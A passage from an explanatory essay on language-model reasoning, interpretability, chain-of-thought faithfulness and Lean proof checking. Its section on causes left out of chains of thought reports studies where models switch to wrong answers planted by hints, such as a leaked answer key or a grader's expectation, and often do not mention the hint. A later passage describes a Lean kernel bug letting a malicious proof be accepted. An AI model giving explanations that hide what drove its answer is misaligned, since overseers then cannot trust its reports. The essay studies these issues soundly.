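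Most studies allow only linear mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed this restriction and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some mapping aligns the two. The most important assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. A complicated enough mapping can then act as a lookup table, identifying the exact input from the activation and assigning it whatever value the algorithm would have at that point.

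They also tested this on Pythia, a family of small language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records which of the two names is repeated and then gives the other one. With non-linear mappings, this algorithm perfectly matched untrained models with random weights at every size, including the two smallest, which never learned the task.

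Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found too many explanations even without such flexible mappings. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of the many ways to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

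The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, meaning every part that might do the job alone. Of these, 85 circuits gave all the right answers. They had about 536 consistent interpretations each, on average, as a series of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. A search in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms, found 159 ways to map them onto the network, all of which passed every intervention test.

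The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because less of the network was unused, but the reduction levelled off at four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation also did not narrow the choice to one.

These networks are much simpler than a language model, and "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are few cases on which two explanations could disagree. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be smaller in large models, but argue that someone would have to demonstrate this. Their point is fair for Gemma's 13 heads, because Hong and colleagues showed that this circuit is enough to choose the right letter but did not rule out other circuits that would also be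 enough.

### Narrowing down the explanations

Restricting the mapping can make a match more informative. When Sutter and colleagues used linear mappings on the largest Pythia model they tested, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task, which is what one would expect if the mapping detected something the model had learned. They call this result suggestive but can't justify the restriction in general, and a model may store some information non-linearly. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may perform part of the computation. Fitting the same mapping to an untrained network is a good control. If the untrained network matches equally well, the match in the trained one is not evidence of what it learned.

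The mapping should also work on inputs that weren't used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear mapping did badly on test sentences with names that weren't in its training data. If it had found where the model records the repeated name, it should have worked on new names too. An ordinary test can therefore expose at least some of the spurious matches that the theorem allows.

Finally, researchers can predict the result of an intervention before they make it. Take the rules "$p$ if $q$ and $r$" and "$q$ if $s$", with the facts $r$ and $s$. If a model derives $q$ on the way to $p$, then replacing its activation for $q$ with one from a puzzle where $q$ is false should change the answer about $p$, even though the text still contains everything needed to derive $p$. If the model has stored the answer or guesses from the number of rules, the replacement should make no difference. The prediction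 must be about new puzzles, because an unrestricted mapping could correctly predict the result of any intervention used to fit it.

Having several surviving explanations matters for some questions but not others. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. We can find out whether a model uses deduction without knowing which heads carry it out. If ten circuits all match a rule to a fact and derive a conclusion, it makes little difference which one the model relies on. It would matter if five of them did this and the other five counted letters, because whether the model uses deduction would then depend on which circuit it relies on.

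### Pietsch: one kind of induction throughout

The choice of description matters even more for claims about all of a model's reasoning. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch argues that language models rely throughout on variational induction, which identifies the circumstances that matter by changing them and observing the effect. For example, a person can find out which switch controls a lamp by flipping the switches one at a time.

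The best argument for this view comes from training. Pietsch imagines four training sentences that each end with a translation. The first gives "Hund" as the German for the English word "dog". The second is the same but calls "dog" a token instead of a word. The third switches from German to French, so it ends in "chien". The fourth keeps German but replaces "dog" with "cat", so it ends in "Katze".

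A model predicting the last word of each sentence will make mistakes unless it learns that "dog" and "German" make a difference and that "word" and "token" do not. Gradient descent reduces such mistakes, so it favours models that pick out the right circumstances. This also explains why developers want varied text and delete repeated sentences, which would be useful evidence if repetition were what counted.

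This is a plausible account of how models learn, but it is harder to test than it seems, because Pietsch holds that one can judge whether the data were varied enough only in hindsight, from the quality of a model's predictions. When Zhang and colleagues' BERT learned to guess from the number of rules, Pietsch could reply that the puzzles did not vary enough. Without an independent measure of variation, he could give the same reply to any failure.

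The account also leaves open what happens when a model answers a question. Pietsch concedes in a footnote that calculating a prediction from a finished model is strictly deduction, and calls the process inductive only when it includes the training. So the same forward pass is deduction if the premises are the model's weights and the prompt, and part of an induction if the premises are the training text. Both descriptions fit every prompt, whether it asks what colour a handful of beans is or which bag the beans came from, so we can't tell from them whether a model has separate circuits for these two questions or a single circuit for both. Pietsch also allows that a model's layers can represent deductive inferences.

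### Zahavy: no abduction

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a claim that could more easily turn out to be false: language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of the abductive "jump" that produces a new scientific theory.

The main example is Einstein's general relativity. Before Einstein, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations almost perfectly. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, and the only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it would have needed Einstein's principles as premises. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive the equations if someone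 supplied those principles. Einstein arrived at the central principle by imagining what a person in free fall would feel, and Zahavy concludes that AI would need a simulated physical world to do something similar.

This is a good argument against treating all discovery as pattern-finding in data. But Einstein's principle, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, is a rule, and inferring it counts as abduction only because Zahavy defines abduction as inferring a case "(or a new Rule)" to explain a surprising result. The 1878 scheme reserves "abduction" for inferring a case. The clearest abduction of that kind in Zahavy's account is a failed one, in which astronomers took Newton's laws (the rule) and Mercury's orbit (the result) and inferred an undiscovered planet, Vulcan (the case). Zahavy suggests that an AI might well prefer this hypothesis to a new theory of space and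 time. If so, it would be capable of abduction in Peirce's 1878 sense.

"Structurally incapable" is also too strong. No operation in a transformer rules out explanatory inference in general, since people have set a transformer's weights by hand so that it compares competing explanations. Zahavy's real objection is that a model trained on text lacks the physical experience that gave Einstein the idea. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) responds that this explanation does not fit Max Planck, who introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts while trying to derive a formula for the radiation of hot bodies. People cannot physically sense those discrete amounts. The paper also reports another critic's objection that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only possible one.

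The mathematics of autumn 2026 is strong evidence against the broadest version of Zahavy's claim. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they needed an algorithm that hundreds of studies had assumed did not exist. Deduction could confirm that the algorithm worked, but the models first had to propose it. Looking for a construction that would produce a desired result is reasoning from result to case, as in abduction, although here a proof removes the uncertainty. The models also had no successful examples to generalise from.

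Zahavy could reply that this was a search within fixed axioms, like the two years Einstein spent looking for the right equations, which the paper counts as deduction. The models also started from a question that people had asked. Zahavy limits the proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences but says that every field, including mathematics, needs the jump. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of the three modes alone accounts for new mathematical content. It describes four routes to such content but leaves open whether they are forms of abduction. So the results refute the claim that models can't produce important new ideas, but not the claim that they can't invent a new physical theory when the old one fits the data.

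*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) reports a more direct experiment on a much smaller scale. It gives models the same problem with and without constraints that rule out their usual answer, to see whether they switch to a correct one. The paper notes that Einstein also had to propose the constraints and the range of possible answers, which the experimenters supply here. To test Zahavy's claim itself, one could train a model only on text written before 1907, when Einstein began work on general relativity, and see whether it ever proposes that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. A success would refute the claim, but a failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1907 than current models learn from.

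## Whether arithmetic makes reasoning faithful or verifiable

Even if a model's arithmetic matches a rule of logic, a particular answer can still be wrong, and so can the explanation that comes with it. Take this argument:

*All robins are birds. Some birds migrate. So some robins migrate.*

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the birds that migrate might all be swallows. Suppose a small model judges arguments by two numbers: $b$ is 1 if the conclusion sounds believable, and $w$ is 1 if all its key words appear in the premises. The model answers "valid" if $b + w - 1.5$ is positive. Here the total is 0.5, so it answers "valid" and adds the explanation "Robins are birds, so the birds that migrate include robins". Someone could check three things:

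- Was the arithmetic done correctly? Yes, 1 + 1 − 1.5 is 0.5.
- Does the explanation describe what produced the answer? No, the answer came from believability and shared words, and the explanation mentions neither.
- Does the conclusion follow from the premises? No.

If the second premise were "All birds migrate", the conclusion would follow, as long as there are any robins. The total would still be 0.5, and the explanation would still leave out what produced that total.

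The first check is the easiest to do on a real language model. An engineer can run the same weights and prompt on a second machine and compare the probabilities, allowing for small differences in rounding. This would reveal a faulty chip, but it would not reveal a fallacy in the model's reasoning, because the second machine would reproduce the fallacy.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

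*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it gives a correct causal account of the computation behind the answer. Among other things, the written steps must affect the answer and include every critical cause. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the first requirement as information passing from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, without bypassing the text. But a text can carry all the information and still mislead. For example, the small model could write "the premises support this" whenever its total was positive, then base its answer on that phrase alone.

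Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested whether models find the answer before or while they write. ("CoT" means chain of thought.) A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write out the equations, fill in B = 5 and finish with A = 1 + 5 and A = 6.

They trained linear probes to read the values of A and B at every token and layer, then tested them on problems with different sums. Before Qwen2.5-7B started its chain of thought, the best probe for A was right 18 per cent of the time, and the best for B about 50 per cent. During the chain, these figures rose to at least 97 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B. All nine models showed the same pattern, and no probe read A correctly more than 26 per cent of the time before the chain began. When a problem included a third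 variable that wasn't needed for the answer, no probe for Qwen read it correctly more than 44 per cent of the time.

Kudo and colleagues then replaced activations, one equation and four layers at a time, with those from a problem with different numbers. Replacements in the later part of the chain often made the model give the other problem's answer, while replacements in the original question had little effect. Each written result depended mainly on the equation just before it, or on the last place where a value it needed appeared.

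This is good evidence that in these problems the answer depends on the written steps. It doesn't explain how the model adds 1 and 5, which happens between one token and the next. The activation at a written "5" also contains the digit itself, so replacing that activation is partly like editing the text. Kudo and colleagues did not study whether the steps were already determined before the model wrote them.

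In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved, altered one written step (for example, by changing a 2 to a 7), deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

| Test | Accuracy without tampering | Wrong answers after one altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
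| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the test was for the model, the more often the error led to a wrong answer. The errors differed between tests, but this explains little of the trend. Altered numbers rarely led to a wrong answer on GSM8K, but did so 64.5 per cent of the time on the harder arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard.

Jia and Mu's conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks goes too far, because the model usually continued with correct steps after the error, and its answer may well have depended on those steps. Kudo and colleagues ruled out this kind of recovery by fixing the text and letting the model produce only the next value. The two results are therefore compatible, since a model can rely on what it writes without relying on every line.

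### Reasoning after the answer is settled

On some questions, a model seems to have its answer long before it appears in the text. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used three methods to predict a model's final answer from each point in its chain of thought: using a probe, making the model answer immediately, and giving the text so far to a second model. On MMLU, the first two methods could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start, well before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

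The slopes of the probe's and the second model's accuracy differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the harder questions but still present. Many MMLU questions only require the model to recall a fact, and the "reasoning" that follows may explain an answer it already has.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used only problems that a model could not solve without a chain of thought. They cut each chain off after every sentence and made the model answer. Its confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and then stayed high. The boundary typically came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the chain for a Gemma 4 model, and 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues found that model family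 mattered more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no influence on the answer. On competition mathematics, they changed a fifth of the numbers either before or after the boundary. gpt-oss-20b's answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95 per cent when they came after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent, so the later text did have some influence.

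In much of this later text, the model checks its work. A genuine check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so getting the same answer without the check can't show that the check was fake. A better test would be to plant an error before the boundary and see whether the later checks catch it.

### Causes that the text leaves out

A chain of thought can affect the answer and still omit something that mattered. Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39 per cent of the time. The chains that left out the hint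 were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity.

Young (not the Young of *AbductionRules*) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer chosen in advance. The table shows how often the models switched to that answer and, when they switched, how often their chains acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Chain acknowledged the hint |
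|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 per cent. Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of this variation. All 12 models work by arithmetic, so arithmetic alone can't make an explanation faithful.

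The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient and the model may have been updated. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case for the rates in the table. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to other models, gave 82.6 per cent overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent.

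Some switches may also have been due to chance. The sixth hint, which only moved the chosen answer to the top of the list, was followed by 186 switches. If about that many happened by chance with each of the other hints, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 switches in the first row. The hint would have had no effect in those cases, so a chain that didn't mention it would have left nothing out.

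Young also compared the chains with the final answers shown to users. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, which doesn't require listing what influenced it. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

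Hint studies test whether a model's chain of thought mentions one known cause of its answer, the planted hint. A chain of thought that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else, and most real questions have no planted hint to look for.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Lean is the proof assistant in which Claude wrote its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The user writes the premises, the conclusion and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules.

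For example, applying the premise "every robin is a bird" to a particular robin gives a proof that this robin is a bird. The kernel accepts the step because the premise must be applied to a robin, and it was. To prove that some robins migrate, someone might start with a bird that migrates and try to use the same premise to show that it is a robin. The kernel would reject this, because the premise doesn't imply that a bird is a robin. The result doesn't depend on whether the conclusion sounds believable or who wrote the proof.

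This is especially useful when nobody could review the work behind a proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that, under the equations for fluid flow, a fluid can start at rest, with only a smooth force acting on it, and reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Reading them would take about 740 years, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

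OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours producing and checking a Lean version. Anyone can rerun the check without reading what the agents wrote, and Quanta Magazine reports that it has given mathematicians confidence in the result.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. According to Lean's manual, the check is meaningful only if it does. The main theorem, as described in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the files containing the Lean proof, is that for every positive viscosity, some smooth starting state and smooth force have no smooth solution that lasts for all time with bounded energy. Someone has to compare this theorem with the Clay Mathematics Institute's official prize problem.

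The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a result that involves an outside force meets the prize's criteria, partly because OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Lean can't check this, but a reader can by consulting the official problem statement, which lists four alternatives. OpenAI's theorems correspond to the two that require a breakdown and allow a force.

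A faulty formal statement can make a famous problem trivial. *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a discussion among Lean users that began eight months before OpenAI's announcement, examined an earlier formal version of the same problem. That version's definition of a lasting solution required an ordinary number to equal infinity, so Mirek Olšák was able to write a short proof that no such solution exists. Its definition of a breakdown mistakenly allowed a solution to cover an empty region of space, where every equation holds because there is no point at which it could fail. Olšák used this in a second short proof to show that breakdowns don't exist either.

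The kernel can also contain mistakes. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers fixed the bug and noted that it did not affect *Comparator*, their tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources (Lean, 2026).

Six days later, Lean fixed another bug, which did work against Comparator. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who found the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. An honest author is unlikely to trigger such bugs by accident. Trusting a Lean proof therefore still means trusting software, but only a small part that everyone uses and can inspect, and a proof can be checked again after each repair.

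### What a checker can confirm in each mode

Lean's guarantee covers only what follows from the premises. That is all a deduction claims, but abduction and induction claim more:

| Reasoning mode | What a proof checker can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The conclusion follows from the premises. | The premises are true. |
| Abduction | The rule and the guessed case would produce the result, and the guess contradicts nothing known. | The guess is true. |
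| Induction | The rule agrees with every recorded case. | The rule holds for other cases. |

In the household example, a checker can confirm that either explanation would account for the lamp and the radio, and that a blown fuse is the more probable one given the stated frequencies. Both are deductions, but someone has to look at the fuse to find out whether it has blown.

A checker can also confirm that one black bean refutes the rule that every bean in the bag is white, but drawing white beans doesn't prove the rule until every bean has been drawn.

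An extra assumption can turn an induction into a deduction. Gray's equation solver worked out the hidden entry in a rule for a row of cells, and its answer was certain. That certainty depended on assuming that one fixed rule governs every cell and that only the cell and its nearest neighbours matter. In a real experiment, the uncertainty would be about whether those assumptions hold.

The Navier–Stokes proof has the same limitation. Lean can check what the equations imply, but a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing it before the speed they predict becomes infinite. Engineers rely on the equations in ordinary conditions because past experiments have agreed with them. This is induction, and no proof about the equations can confirm that future experiments will also agree.

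### Systems with readable steps

The gap between text and computation may be a problem with language models rather than with reasoning by arithmetic. Domingos points out that users of tensor logic can extract the inferred tensors at any point, which makes the reasoning highly transparent. To explain why Ann is Cy's aunt, a user can look up two entries, one for Ann as Bob's sister and one for Bob as Cy's parent. Those entries produced the answer, so the explanation is faithful by design. The conclusion also follows from them and the aunt rule, so anyone can verify it.

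This argument is correct for tables of 0s and 1s with known meanings, and a chain of thought offers no such guarantee. But researchers can extract a tensor without being able to interpret it. They can already extract every activation from an open-weight language model, and Domingos's own equations for a transformer produce tensors that are just as hard to interpret. The aunt table is readable because someone decided what its rows, columns and entries mean, and the rule that fills it is consistent with those meanings.

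Learning can make arithmetic reasoning harder to interpret. Domingos describes how a program can break a table of data into smaller learned tables, then apply a threshold to turn them into "invented" relations. Nobody chose what these relations mean, so a reader has to work it out from their entries, much as researchers have to work out what attention heads do. Learned embeddings add another difficulty. If a conclusion about Tokyo carries over to Kyoto because the two are similar, a complete explanation has to include every other city that contributed, however slightly.

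As a compromise, a language model can translate a question into a program that does the reasoning. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model writes the program in Python or Datalog, and running it gives the answer. The program is a faithful account of everything after the translation. But if the model translated "some birds migrate" as "all birds migrate", the program would correctly deduce, from a premise nobody had stated, that robins migrate. Young adds that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't be translated into symbols.

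To be a realistic alternative to current language models, a system with readable tensors would have to pass several tests at their scale:

- It should handle ordinary text about as well as they do. The evidence so far is far from this: Shah and Zadrozny's tensor logic model fell well short of the best methods even on a benchmark of ready-made facts.
- Its labels should be accurate. Changing an entry in the aunt table should change answers that depend on who is whose aunt and leave unrelated answers alone, including for families that were not in the training data.
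- The readable part should be enough to produce the answers. Researchers could replace every intermediate tensor with the 0s and 1s that a reader sees and run the rest of the program. If accuracy fell sharply, the original fractions must have carried information that the reader's version leaves out.
- Its explanations should be short enough to follow. A derivation with a million readable steps could be faithful, and a computer could verify it, but no person could use it to understand the answer.
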